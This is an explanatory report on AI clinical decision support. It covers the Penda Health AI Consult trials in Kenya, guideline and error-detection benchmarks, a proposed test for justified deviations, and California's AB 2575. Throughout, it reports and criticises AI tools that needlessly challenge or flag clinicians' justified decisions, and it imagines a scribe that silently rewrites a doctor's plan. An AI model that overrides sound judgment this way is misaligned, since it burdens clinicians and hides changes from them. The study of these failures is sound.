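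The number of errors a model confirms also depends on the standard for what counts as an error. Fox and colleagues gave a model the same 1,295 suspected errors twice. It confirmed 9.3 percent when told to refute a suspected error whenever it reasonably could, and 79 percent when told to apply the standard of an informal review before signing. Under the first standard, "increase as tolerated" might well pass as an acceptable summary. A hospital that wants to protect deliberate deviations would have to decide in advance that losing an unusual dose or the reason for it is an error.

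### The next reader

Other models increasingly read clinical notes too. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) tested how one model handles a subtle distortion written by another. They took the records of 300 hospital patients and had a model add an unsupported diagnosis to an existing note as a possibility. A second model then summarized the hospital stay.

The main model tested included the added diagnosis in its summary in 24.6 percent of cases when it was related to the patient's main illness, and in 16.1 percent when it was not. The model nearly always described the diagnosis as possible, not confirmed. Standard measures of summary quality did not detect the difference. A clinician reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and considered 14 of the added diagnoses truly unsupported. Seven of those 14 appeared in the summaries, and the clinician thought five of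 the seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in care.

The experiment shows that a small distortion can spread through a record, but it used added diagnoses, not missing reasons, so its results only suggest what would happen to the woman on sertraline. Her record would contain a low dose, an instruction to increase it and nothing about her reactions to earlier drugs. A model reviewing it could reasonably recommend 50 mg, and a second model checking that recommendation against the same record would have no basis for objecting.

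## AI warnings to clinicians in Nairobi clinics

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who train for three years, intern under supervision for another, and then treat people of all ages for almost any complaint. Since January 2025, a language model tool called AI Consult has checked some of these clinicians' decisions while they work. It can warn about a deviation from guidelines while the patient is still in the room, early enough to prevent a mistake or to make the clinician give up a sound plan.

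### Green, yellow and red

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool works. Whenever a clinician finishes typing in the field for the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines and moves on, the software sends the record so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o. When the model checks a treatment, it therefore has the patient's age, vital signs, test results and diagnosis, as well as the clinician's free-text notes. It returns a color, a reason and a suggested action in less than three seconds on average.

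| Color | Typical treatment | What appears | What the clinician must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Complete and in line with guidelines | A check mark | Nothing |
| Yellow | An acceptable drug that is not the first choice | A ringing bell | Nothing, but can open the comment |
| Red | An unsafe or unnecessary drug, or a missing essential one | A pop-up | Read and acknowledge it before continuing |

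In one case, a clinician prescribed metronidazole, an antibiotic, for a 17-month-old with diarrhea whose stool sample contained no parasites. The clinician removed the drug after receiving a red warning that it was not indicated.

A clinician can acknowledge a red warning and leave the plan unchanged. Korom and colleagues do not describe a step where the clinician gives a reason for doing so.

Penda needed several attempts to get the timing of the check right. It first ran the check when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back.

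### Fewer errors in the records

Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to the tool. For the other half, it recorded the colors without displaying them. The reported total was 39,849 visits, although the published figures for the two groups add up to 39,579.

A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They scored each part of a visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The error rates below are calculated from the published reductions in errors.

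| | Relative reduction | Error rate without the tool | Error rate with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 28% | 19% |
| Investigations | 10% | 35% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 13% | 57% | 49% |

The reduction for investigations was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for differences between clinicians, clinics and patients.

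The scale allowed some deviations, since a safe and reasonable treatment that was not the usual first choice scored 3. But an antibiotic with no documented reason scored 1, so prescribing one for a good reason that the clinician never wrote down would have counted as an error. The physicians' agreement beyond chance on whether a treatment contained an error was low, at 0.22, about the same as among the reviewers in the HyperCritic study.

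Better notes may explain part of the improvement, because the raters judged only from the record. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

Patients did not report a clear benefit. When Penda called them eight days later, 3.8 percent of those whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of the others. That difference could be due to chance, and only about 39 percent of patients answered. Visits also took longer when clinicians had the tool, with a median of 16.4 minutes instead of 13.0.

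Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, and the researchers found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm. Two reports concerned deaths that the warnings might have prevented. One patient was a young adult with chest pain whose clinician was in the group without the tool and so did not see several red warnings. The other was an infant with low oxygen, for whom the model had recommended oxygen. The infant died early in the rollout, when red warnings did not appear reliably, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them.

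### Setting the threshold

Penda controlled how readily the model raised a red warning mainly by editing the prompt and adding examples of each color. In early tests, too many red warnings were about gaps in the patient's history. The missing details were often relevant, but recording all of them would have changed how the clinics worked, so Penda relaxed the standard. Missing vital signs could still trigger a red warning. Penda also stopped the model from requesting tests that its clinics did not offer.

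A software fault also caused needless warnings. Acknowledging a red warning about an earlier step triggered a new check of whatever the clinician was typing. The half-finished note could then produce another red warning, and the cycle could repeat. Engineers removed this trigger before the rollout.

Clinicians could rate each response with a thumbs up or down, but they rated only one in eight. About 13 percent of ratings were negative in the first two weeks, and 4 to 7 percent in later weeks. Penda used complaints and ratings to reduce unwelcome interruptions. This does not necessarily reduce challenges to justified deviations, because clinicians may welcome a wrong warning or resent a correct one.

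The prompt included some Kenyan practice. For urinary infections, it listed nitrofurantoin and cephalosporins as first choices and advised against starting with co-trimoxazole because of its role in managing tuberculosis in Kenya. It gave the World Health Organization's fluid doses for dehydrated children. It also identified Zefcolin as a cough syrup, since the name could be mistaken for that of a cephalosporin. For most other conditions, it only included an instruction to follow local guidelines, so the model had to rely on its training. Clinicians asked for better coverage of Kenyan guidance on meningitis, heart attacks and dangerously high blood pressure.

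The treatment prompt contained no instruction for cases where a clinician had recorded a reason for deviating. One clinician complained of red warnings about injections "even after documenting that my patient vomits everything". An injection is a sensible choice for someone who cannot keep tablets down. One complaint doesn't show how often this happened, but the NHS model made the same mistake when it flagged prescriptions despite comments that explained them.

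### Warnings left in red

To track whether clinicians acted on the warnings, Penda measured the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the last response in at least one category was red. At first, the rate was 35 to 40 percent whether or not clinicians could see the warnings. Penda then began coaching clinicians and showing them how their rates compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20 percent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40 percent among the others. By the end, the 10 percent of clinicians with the lowest rates left no visits in red.

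A red warning left unresolved at the end of a visit can mean that the clinician missed it, didn't read it or disagreed with it. Korom and colleagues acknowledge all three possibilities, but Penda's ranking counted every unresolved warning as a failure, so a clinician who was right to disagree would have moved down the ranking. Before the coaching began, Penda reviewed the red warnings and found them generally good. The study does not report a separate review of clinicians' decisions to go against them.

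The physicians' ratings provide an indirect check. The table shows the share of visits in which the physicians found an error in each category, grouped by the last color for that category.

| Last color | Treatment | Diagnosis | Investigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 68.1% | 46.2% | 29.4% |
| Yellow | 54.0% | 35.3% | 32.5% |
| Green | 33.6% | 20.5% | 30.7% |

The physicians found no error in about a third of the treatments that were still red, and they found an error in a third of the treatments the model had marked green. For investigations, the color did not indicate whether there was an error.

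The figures include clinicians who never saw the warnings because the tool was running silently for them. The physicians also rated the treatment as a whole, so they may have found an error unrelated to the warning. For both reasons, the figures don't show that clinicians were right in a third of their overrides.

Clinicians with the tool also began to trigger fewer red warnings. The share of their visits in which the first response in any category was red fell from 45 to 35 percent, while it stayed between 45 and 50 percent in the other group. Korom and colleagues interpret this as learning, and the lower error rates support this interpretation. But like the doctors in India who stopped prescribing flagged drug pairs, some clinicians may also have learned to avoid choices that were occasionally right.

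### The follow-up trial

Researchers from Kenya and Britain, together with Penda staff, then tested almost the same tool in more clinics and followed patients more closely. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports the trial, which randomized 103 clinical officers in all 16 clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Unlike in the earlier study, clinicians received no extra incentives to follow the advice.

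The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failure occurred in 2.2 percent of patients with the tool and 2.0 percent without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds were 23 percent lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the two groups had different proportions of patients from each clinic. One clinic supplied 23 percent of the patients in the group with the tool and 9 percent of the others.

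The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, but it could have missed smaller benefits and those that take longer than 14 days to appear. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a clinical officer who credits AI Consult with helping her find an infant's heart defect. She believes she would otherwise have sent the child home.

Six Kenyan family physicians also reviewed 1,000 red warnings and what clinicians did about them. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered only 284 of the 1,000 decisions justified. That figure includes decisions to follow the advice, so it doesn't measure how often overrides were right. At least 484 of the 716 unjustified decisions involved following some or all of the advice, since clinicians rejected it completely in only 232 cases. The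 panel had approved of most of the advice, so in many cases it probably objected to clinicians leaving parts of it out.

The panel's approval of the advice is weaker evidence about whether the AI challenged clinicians needlessly, because advice to add a follow-up appointment can be safe even if the clinician had a good reason for not planning one.

### When wrong advice displaces a right decision

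An earlier version of AI Consult provides some evidence of what happens when the advice is bad. Clinicians had to press a button to use it and choose one of four prompts (*Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*). For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024 in which clinicians had used the most detailed prompt.

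The reviewers judged that 99 percent of the responses at least mostly agreed with local guidelines. But they also found potentially harmful advice in 115 responses (7.8 percent), so agreement with guidelines did not guarantee good advice for the patient. Some errors came from a lack of local knowledge. For example, the model treated an oxygen level of 95 percent as abnormal, although that can be normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 meters.

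Clinicians fully or partly adopted the harmful advice in 67 of the 115 cases (58 percent). By the researchers' calculation, they acted on only 22 percent of the beneficial advice. A later audit of the most serious cases suggests an explanation for this gap. In most of them, the model had left something out or endorsed a mistake already in the clinician's notes, and a clinician who "adopted" such an endorsement had kept the original plan. The 58 percent therefore probably overstates how often the model changed a clinician's mind for the worse. The researchers found no patients who came to harm as a result of the advice.

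Experiments can measure this more directly by comparing a clinician's judgment with and without advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in tissue samples, then saw a program's estimate. In 560 assessments, the advice moved their estimates across an important 25 percent threshold 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of those cases and abandoned a correct judgment in 38, or about 7 percent of all assessments. Time pressure did not make them abandon correct judgments more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

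*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a much lower rate from a randomized trial of lung pathology software. Pathologists became less accurate with the software in 32 of 5,264 observations (0.6 percent), and in 12 of these they had adopted its wrong answer. But the software was wrong only 120 times, so they gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in 10 percent of the cases where they could have. That rate is more relevant than the 0.6 percent to a clinician whose justified plan has just triggered a red warning.

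Explaining an AI's advice may not protect clinicians from its mistakes. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, even when the software displayed a visual explanation. AI Consult's written reasons could have a different effect, but they could also make a mistaken warning more convincing.

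The pathology experiments are an imperfect guide to how clinicians in Nairobi respond to AI warnings. Pathologists reading the same slide are looking for the same answer, whereas a clinician may have information about the patient that the model lacks, which could make the clinician more confident. However, the pathologists did not have a manager tracking how often they disagreed with the software.

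Penda's silent mode would make a blinded review of justified deviations easier than in the alert trials, because the software logged each plan before any warning could change it. Physicians could pick out the sound plans among those first marked red, and researchers could then compare how often clinicians in each group dropped those plans.

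## Testing models on justified exceptions

Penda learned how its tool behaved by using it with patients. A hospital choosing a model would rather know beforehand, but often has little information beyond benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a rule for scoring the answers. Benchmarks based on guidelines mostly measure how often a model recommends what the guideline recommends. Such a benchmark may include no patients for whom the guideline's advice is wrong, so a model can get a top score without being tested on them.

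### What guideline benchmarks reward

*A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (Tan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses 32,155 recommendations extracted from 3,418 guidelines. For each one, a language model wrote a conversation in which a clinician applies the recommendation to a patient. In the detection test, the model being tested reads the whole conversation and has to identify the recommendation. In the adherence test, the conversation stops just before the clinician's advice, and the model writes the next reply. Another model scores that reply 1 if it contains the recommendation and 0 if it does not.

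Eight models released between April 2024 and August 2025 detected 71.1 to 89.6 percent of the recommendations but adhered to only 21.8 to 63.2 percent. Tan and colleagues conclude that models' knowledge of guidelines is better than their application of them. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, which allows each model only one reply. A reply that asked about the patient's other illnesses before giving advice would score 0, although a careful clinician might well start the same way. The overall rate also weights every recommendation equally, even though guideline panels expect many patients to decline a conditional one.

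The adherence test cannot detect whether a model follows guidelines even when an exception is justified. The model that wrote the conversations had instructions to create situations that suited the recommendation, and clinicians who checked 1,500 conversations found that nearly all of them met this requirement. Following the guideline is therefore almost always the right answer.

*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) allows for more variation. The researchers used 354 articles from the US edition of BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians. Software turned the treatment advice into decision trees, with branches for severity, other illnesses, contraindications and earlier treatments. It then generated patient scenarios from the articles, and the researchers selected 3,200. An automated grader scores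 the model's plan for each scenario from 1 (dangerous) to 4 (acceptable), and adherence is the share of plans that score 4.

| What Gemini 3.8 Flash received | Adherence |
|---|---|
| The patient's description | 83.1% |
| The description and web search results | 83.4% |
| The description and the full article | 92.4% |
| The description and the relevant excerpt | 96.2% |

*AusClinBench* (2026) tested 28 models on 142 questions about Australian rules and similarly found that most errors disappeared when the model received the rule. Much of the difficulty in tests like these is finding the right text.

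The decision trees do contain exceptions. For example, uncomplicated back pain of less than six weeks does not call for a scan, but back pain with weakness in the foot does. When the back pain came with foot weakness, Gemini ordered the scan in most runs if it was given the excerpt. If it was given the full article, it usually applied the general rule and delayed the scan, which the benchmark rightly counts as a failure to recognize an exception.

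But the article describes all of these exceptions. Automated checks flagged any clinical logic that was absent from the article, so a reason it did not mention was unlikely to enter the test. The frail woman who wanted fewer pills would appear only if the article had a branch for patients like her.

The grader can give a 4 to a plan that differs from the reference but is clinically appropriate, such as one that uses an equivalent drug from the same class or postpones a non-urgent test. But even with the excerpt, about 1 percent of Gemini's answers lost points, mainly because they made an immediate step conditional or treated an urgent case as routine. Deducting points for this is fair when a patient may be having a stroke, but it would be less fair if the model held back because something about the patient did not fit the guideline.

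The researchers also gave models the wrong edition of an article, either one for another country or an outdated one. One scenario concerns a 46-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and a low risk of heart disease. The US edition recommends a statin for her, while the international edition, following British guidance, does not. Every model adhered less well with a wrong edition than with no guideline at all. The models' tendency to follow the text they were given produced the 96.2 percent, but it becomes a weakness when the text does not suit the patient.

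Researchers could test how a model handles justified deviations by giving it last year's edition of a guideline and an order that follows this year's, then checking whether it objects. Bergamaschi and colleagues already have 630 scenarios built around recently revised advice.

Nine primary care physicians also wrote plans for 200 of the scenarios. Of their plans, 50.5 percent were adherent, rising to 70.0 percent after the physicians saw a model's recommendation. More than half of the scenarios involved hospital or specialist care, which partly explains the low starting figure. The researchers acknowledge that their scoring penalizes omissions more than superfluous tests, so it favors long checklists. A physician who left out a test because its result would not change the treatment could lose points for a sound decision. The researchers also acknowledge that real care "frequently requires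 departing from standardized pathways", but their scoring has no category for justified departures.

### Why exceptions are missing

Justified deviations are hard to score, so researchers have practical reasons to exclude them. *CancerGUIDE* (Unell, Codella and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could find the guideline's treatment for lung cancer patients. To produce the correct answers, 13 oncologists spent more than 130 hours tracing the guideline's path for 121 patients. The researchers chose this over using the treatments patients actually received, because those also reflect patients' preferences, drug availability, local protocols and doctors' experience. This makes sense for measuring adherence, but it excludes some of the main reasons for justified deviations.

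*LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) used real advice that physicians gave on online medical forums. A model compared each piece of advice with guidelines and other medical literature, and the researchers discarded the whole case if any of the advice contradicted these sources. This removes bad advice, but it can also remove cases in which a physician had a good reason to advise against the usual treatment.

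Even after this filtering, failure to adapt was a common problem. The researchers had GPT-4.1 classify the causes of the 100 lowest-scoring answers from each of several leading models. It attributed 22 to 32 percent of the failures to applying a guideline too broadly, and another 35 to 48 percent to neglecting the patient's circumstances. These are a model's classifications, and the lowest-scoring answers are not typical, but the pattern resembles the NHS study, where most failures were also contextual.

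Methods for improving adherence can have the same limits. In *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning*, Bhatt and Zitnik (2026) note that clinicians can reach the same decision by several valid routes, so training a model to match only one penalizes the others. Their training method compares the model's reasoning with several plausible routes, but gives credit only if the final answer is the expected one. Like the Asgaard design, it is better suited to doctors who take a different route to the same goal than to those who have a different goal.

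*More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes MedDEx, a system that holds a language model strictly to a guideline. The model reads the record and fills in a list of conditions, such as the stage of a cancer. Fixed rules then select the guideline's branch, and the model writes a plan using only the options that branch allows. The design has the advantage that the same conditions always lead to the same branch and a doctor can see which ones mattered. But a patient's circumstances can change the branch only if a rule covers them. On one benchmark, MedDEx raised a small model's agreement with the expected conclusions from 83.2 to 96.3 percent, and it had the highest agreement of the methods compared. Because it achieved this with no way to choose a treatment outside the guideline, a high adherence score is poor evidence that software can handle a justified deviation.

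### Correcting notes and learning exceptions

Tests of error detection come closer to the problem because they also measure false alarms. *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,848 clinical texts, 54 percent with one planted error and the rest correct. Most come from medical exam questions, with either the right or a wrong answer written into the patient's story. The others are hospital notes, and medical students altered half of these by adding an error that contradicted at least two other parts of the note.

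In one test, a model has to decide whether a clinical note contains an error, find the sentence with the error and correct it. One note describes a woman who has had painful, stiff hands since shortly after a minor infection, and ends with "Methotrexate is given". The expected correction is "Prednisone is given". Two doctors who took the test judged 80 and 72 percent of the notes correctly. The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged 70 percent correctly.

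The instructions tell the model that the text is either correct or contains one error. If a treatment looks wrong, the model can only replace it, because it cannot ask why the doctor chose methotrexate. This is harmless in a test, but a model trained to do well on it would get a lot of practice replacing unusual treatments with usual ones. A scribe that did this without telling the doctor would be rewriting the doctor's plan. MEDEC also has no category for an unusual treatment chosen for a good reason. Its correct texts contain either the exam's answer or the original hospital note.

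In *Guideline-Based Medical Reasoning in LLMs* (2025, revised 2026), the Heidelberg researchers Staniek, Sokolov and Riezler trained models directly on exceptions to intensive care scoring systems. One such system, SOFA, rates the failure of each of six organ systems from 0 to 4 using measurements such as blood tests. The researchers added exceptions that change a score if the patient has a certain diagnosis or treatment. For example, a rule might give every patient on dialysis the highest kidney score, whatever the blood test shows.

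A small model trained on worked examples applied the rules and exceptions almost perfectly to new patients, even when a diagnosis code had not appeared in training but belonged to a familiar group. Much larger models given the rules and one example in their instructions did far worse. Training on worked examples could help with recurring exceptions, such as the two-tablet doses that the NHS model flagged as duplicates despite its instructions.

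However, these exceptions apply in the same way to every patient with a given code or treatment, and the researchers simulated the doctors' corrections. Staniek and colleagues note that they did not test clinically new exceptions. If a doctor halves a dose so that a patient can attend a wedding, no one could have listed that exception in advance, so a model has to judge the doctor's reason to respond well.

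### The same note with and without an error

Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, measured missed errors and false alarms in the same models. They used the exam-based part of MEDEC and three similar collections, in English, Chinese and Japanese. Each erroneous note is paired with a correct version that differs in one sentence. The model sees the two notes separately and passes the pair only if it flags the erroneous note and clears the correct one. Random guessing would pass about 25 percent of pairs.

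Thirteen of the 15 models did worse than that. The table shows averages across the four collections.

| Model | Erroneous notes flagged | Correct notes cleared | Pairs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-32B | 69.4% | 51.4% | 28.0% |
| UltraMedical 70B | 47.0% | 73.5% | 25.7% |
| MedGemma 27B | 61.2% | 56.0% | 23.1% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 94.2% | 7.2% | 4.6% |

The common F1 score hides this problem. It combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flags that are correct. A program that flags every note in an even mix of erroneous and correct notes has an F1 of 0.67. UltraMedical 70B, with the rates in the table, would get about 0.54, even though it can tell some erroneous notes from correct ones. On the MEDEC notes, the three models with the highest F1 scores, including Gemma 3-4B, passed the fewest pairs.

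The models were much better at finding the relevant sentence than at judging whether it was correct. When a model flagged both notes in a MEDEC pair, it cited the relevant sentence in both about 38 percent of the time. In those cases, it flagged the treatment that mattered whether that treatment was right or wrong. In a clinic, this would lead to needless challenges to the decisions a doctor had thought hardest about.

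The researchers also tried telling the models to answer "no error" if the evidence was ambiguous. Seven of the 15 models switched from flagging too much to flagging too little on at least one collection, and at least 13 still passed fewer than 25 percent of pairs.

Most of these models are small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers, and they are well behind the best models of late 2026. GPT-5 mini, a somewhat stronger model, passed 42.3 percent of the MEDEC pairs. The correct notes in MEDEC also aren't examples of justified deviations, since most contain the standard answer to an exam question. ClinAuth's simulated treatment reviews have the same limit. A model could do well on either test and still object to every sound departure from a guideline.

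### One order in four versions

A more direct test would keep the off-guideline order the same and change only the clinician's reason for it. The design below is a proposal and uses an invented patient.

A doctor prescribes warfarin to a 76-year-old man with atrial fibrillation. Guidelines generally prefer newer anticoagulants such as apixaban for patients like him. One good reason to deviate is that he takes phenytoin for epilepsy. Phenytoin can lower apixaban levels in the blood and leave him unprotected against a stroke. It also affects warfarin, but regular INR tests let the doctor adjust the dose.

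| Version | What the model receives with the order | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Good reason | "Takes phenytoin, which lowers apixaban levels" | Accept the order |
| Bad reason | "Warfarin is less likely to cause bleeding in the brain" | Flag it and explain that the opposite is true |
| No reason | Nothing | Ask why |
| Reason only in the chart | An old letter from a neurologist that mentions phenytoin | Accept the order, or ask whether phenytoin is the reason |

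A model that objects to every deviation fails when the clinician's reason is good. A model that never objects, or that accepts any explanation, fails when the reason sounds medical but is false. In the chart version, the relevant fact is in a letter, which should be among dozens of irrelevant documents, as it would be in a real record. This version tests whether the model finds the fact and gives it proper weight.

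Cases that leave out the doctor's reason need a second step. Before the test, the researchers would randomly assign each case a good or bad reason. If the model asks for the reason, they would provide it and have the model respond again. Without this step, the model could earn full credit for asking a question and then ignoring the answer.

A panel of clinicians would judge the orders, and the test would grade each response against their verdict.

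| Model's response | Panel accepts the deviation | Panel rejects the deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Correct | Missed error |
| Flag | Needless challenge | Error pointed out |
| Question | Needless challenge, but a mild one | Useful if the model acts on the answer |
| Block | Needless challenge, possibly with a harmful delay | Error stopped |
| Silent rewriting | Failure | Failure |

A model that rewrites the order fails in both columns because the doctor does not learn that the plan has changed. The test can detect this only if it includes drafting tasks, such as a discharge letter, and compares the drug and dose in the draft with those in the order. Otherwise, a model that says nothing about warfarin but lists apixaban in the letter would seem to have accepted the order.

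Real cases would be better than invented ones, and recorded exceptions that peers have already reviewed, like those at Northwestern, would be a good source. The panel should reach its verdicts before anyone sees a model's answer, unlike in the NHS study. It should also have the full chart and, ideally, interview the doctor, so that it does not assume the doctor had no reason just because none was recorded.

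The results should include how often the panel disagreed. Suppose five clinicians judge 200 deviations, and at least four agree on 140 but they split three to two on the other 60. A model that sides with the minority in a split case has not clearly made a mistake, so its score on the 140 should be reported separately. For the other 60, it would be more useful to report what the model did, since a block is hard to defend when two of five experts would have accepted the order. Split cases could be common, given how little the HyperCritic and Penda reviewers agreed.

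The researchers could also compare each clinician's verdicts with those of the rest of the panel. If clinicians match their colleagues 85 percent of the time, a model that matches the panel 83 percent of the time is doing about as well as anyone could expect, though its score might look like a failure without that comparison.

### Two assistants and 1,000 deviations

An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice of score matters. Doctors at a hospital make 1,000 deviations, 300 of them unjustified. Assistant A flags all 1,000. Assistant B flags 240 of the 300 unjustified deviations and 140 of the 700 justified ones.

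| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 1,000 | 380 |
| Errors caught | 300 | 240 |
| Missed errors | 0 | 60 |
| Needless challenges | 700 | 140 |
| Precision | 30% | 63% |

A score that counts only the errors caught ranks Assistant A first, with 100 percent against 80 percent. But Assistant A flags every deviation, whether or not it is justified, which a single line of code could also do.

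Scoring by pairs shows this. Assistant A passes no pairs, because it never accepts a justified deviation. Assistant B judges about 80 percent of each kind of case correctly, so it would pass about 64 percent of pairs (0.8 × 0.8) if its success on one case in a pair were unrelated to its success on the other. The real figure might be lower, because all the models Zhang and Beheshti tested passed fewer pairs than this calculation predicts.

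Assistant B also has the higher F1 here, 0.71 to 0.46. F1 is misleading mainly when the alternatives are barely better than guessing, as most of the models in their study were.

The hospital might still reasonably choose Assistant A, which would flag 60 errors that Assistant B misses. To catch those 60, the hospital would have to accept 560 more needless challenges, or about nine for each error. That could be worthwhile if the errors were often fatal and each challenge took a few seconds, but not if most of the errors were minor or doctors stopped reading the flags.

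### When a challenge is worth making

The same comparison gives a rule for a single order. Let *p* be the chance that the deviation is a mistake, *b* the benefit of challenging a mistake, and *c* the cost of challenging a justified deviation. On average, a challenge brings a benefit of *p* × *b* and a cost of (1 − *p*) × *c*. It is worth making if the benefit is larger:

*p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

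Rearranging this gives the threshold:

*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*)

Suppose a needless question does 1 unit of harm and a certain serious error does 30. Doctors correct the error in 3 out of 10 cases when software asks about it, so asking about a real error prevents 9 units of harm on average. The software should ask if the chance that the order is a mistake is greater than 1 / (9 + 1), or 10 percent.

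Of the 620 deviations that Assistant B does not challenge, 60 (9.7 percent) are mistakes. This is just under the threshold, so the burden of challenging all of them would slightly outweigh the benefit. At these values, the hospital should slightly prefer Assistant B. If preventing an error were worth 40 units instead of 30, the threshold would fall to about 8 percent and Assistant A would be the better choice.

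If alert fatigue leads doctors to correct only 1 error in 10, the benefit of asking falls from 9 to 3 and the threshold rises to 25 percent. Software that asks too often can therefore reduce the benefit of its own questions. Values of *b* and *c* measured in a trial where the software asks few questions may not hold once it asks many.

A block has a different benefit and cost. Suppose it always prevents the error, for a benefit of 30, but costs 20 units when the order was justified. Its average value is 30*p* − 20(1 − *p*), or 50*p* − 20. The value of a question is 9*p* − (1 − *p*), or 10*p* − 1. Blocking beats asking only if 50*p* − 20 is more than 10*p* − 1, which means *p* has to exceed 47.5 percent. With these numbers, the best choices are:

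- below 10 percent, stay silent;
- between 10 and 47.5 percent, ask;
- above 47.5 percent, block.

If the patient needs the drug urgently, a needless block might do 60 units of harm, so the software should block only if the chance of a mistake is above about 74 percent. A hospital that uses the same cutoff for a statin and an emergency antibiotic will have the wrong cutoff for at least one of them.

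Asking also helps because the answer changes *p*. When the doctor orders warfarin without an explanation, the software might estimate a 40 percent chance of a mistake, so it should ask why. If the doctor mentions phenytoin, the chance drops to perhaps 3 percent, and the software should accept the order. Persell's panel rejected a similar share of specific medical reasons. If the doctor answers that warfarin causes less bleeding in the brain, a mistake is nearly certain.

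The rule works only if the software estimates *p* well. To check this, researchers could group deviations by the model's estimate. The panel should reject about 20 percent of the orders that the model gives a 20 percent chance of being mistaken. If the panel rejects only 5 percent, the model will challenge many orders it should let pass.

Such estimates could come from how consistently models answer. Unell and colleagues used agreement between repeated runs and between different models to predict whether a model had found the right guideline treatment. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, their method scored the correct one higher about 80 percent of the time. But models can agree on the guideline's treatment when it is wrong for the patient. If they agree that most people with atrial fibrillation should take apixaban, that is little evidence that a man who takes phenytoin should.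 The method would therefore need testing on justified deviations before a hospital used it to decide which orders to challenge.

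## Laws on a clinician's right to override AI

A clinician with a good reason to deviate may still hold back if disagreeing with the software could lead to trouble with an employer or a court. Penda created this kind of pressure by ranking clinicians by unresolved warnings. In 2026 California's legislature passed two bills about clinicians and AI advice. Governor Gavin Newsom signed one and vetoed the other on September 30.

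### The bill California's governor vetoed

Assemblymember Liz Ortega introduced the vetoed bill, AB 2575, in February. The California Nurses Association and the California Labor Federation sponsored it, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026).

An early version of California's Assembly Bill 2575 would have required hospitals, clinics and medical practices to tell their staff in writing that they may override clinical decision support. The California Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading* (2026), an analysis of the April text, lists three grounds for an override: it is appropriate for the patient, the standard of care requires it, or the law requires it. The standard of care is the care a reasonably competent clinician would provide in the same situation. The marked-up text of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2575* (2026) shows that legislators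 later dropped the first ground and, in June, removed the notice requirement altogether.

The first ground would have covered many justified deviations that the other two do not. Stopping the frail woman's statin is appropriate for her, but continuing it might also meet the standard of care. Under the narrower wording, her doctor could not easily argue that the override was necessary.

The final bill had three main provisions, according to the digest published by CalMatters (2026):

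- It declared that workers who care directly for patients should be free to use their professional judgment.
- It barred employers from retaliating against them for doing so. Workers could complain to the Labor Commissioner, the official who enforces California's labor laws.
- It limited a defense that developers and health care organizations could use when a patient sued over harm from decision support.

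The third provision of AB 2575 would have barred developers from using an argument called superseding cause. Suppose a program recommends ten times the right dose of a drug, a nurse gives it, and the patient has a seizure. Without the provision, the developer might argue that the nurse should have overridden the program, and that her failure to do so breaks the causal link between the software and the seizure. If a court agreed, the developer would owe nothing. Under the June text, however, the developer could still present evidence that the nurse shared the blame, so the bill would not have moved all the responsibility from clinicians to companies.

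### Nurses, hospitals and the Labor Commissioner

National Nurses United, a nurses' union that backed the bill, argued that health care workers must be able to override unsafe AI output without fearing retaliation. It also wanted to make it harder for developers and employers to escape responsibility for harm. These arguments support each other because a nurse is at risk either way if her employer can punish her for overriding the software and blame her in court for not overriding it.

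In their letter *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), the California Hospital Association and a coalition that included physicians' groups and health insurers urged senators to reject the bill. They warned that workers could override decision support without supervision and ignore information that might save a patient's life. They also argued that an employer could face liability for correcting a clinician's mistake through discipline or peer review. They objected to paperwork about how each system worked, but the final bill did not require any.

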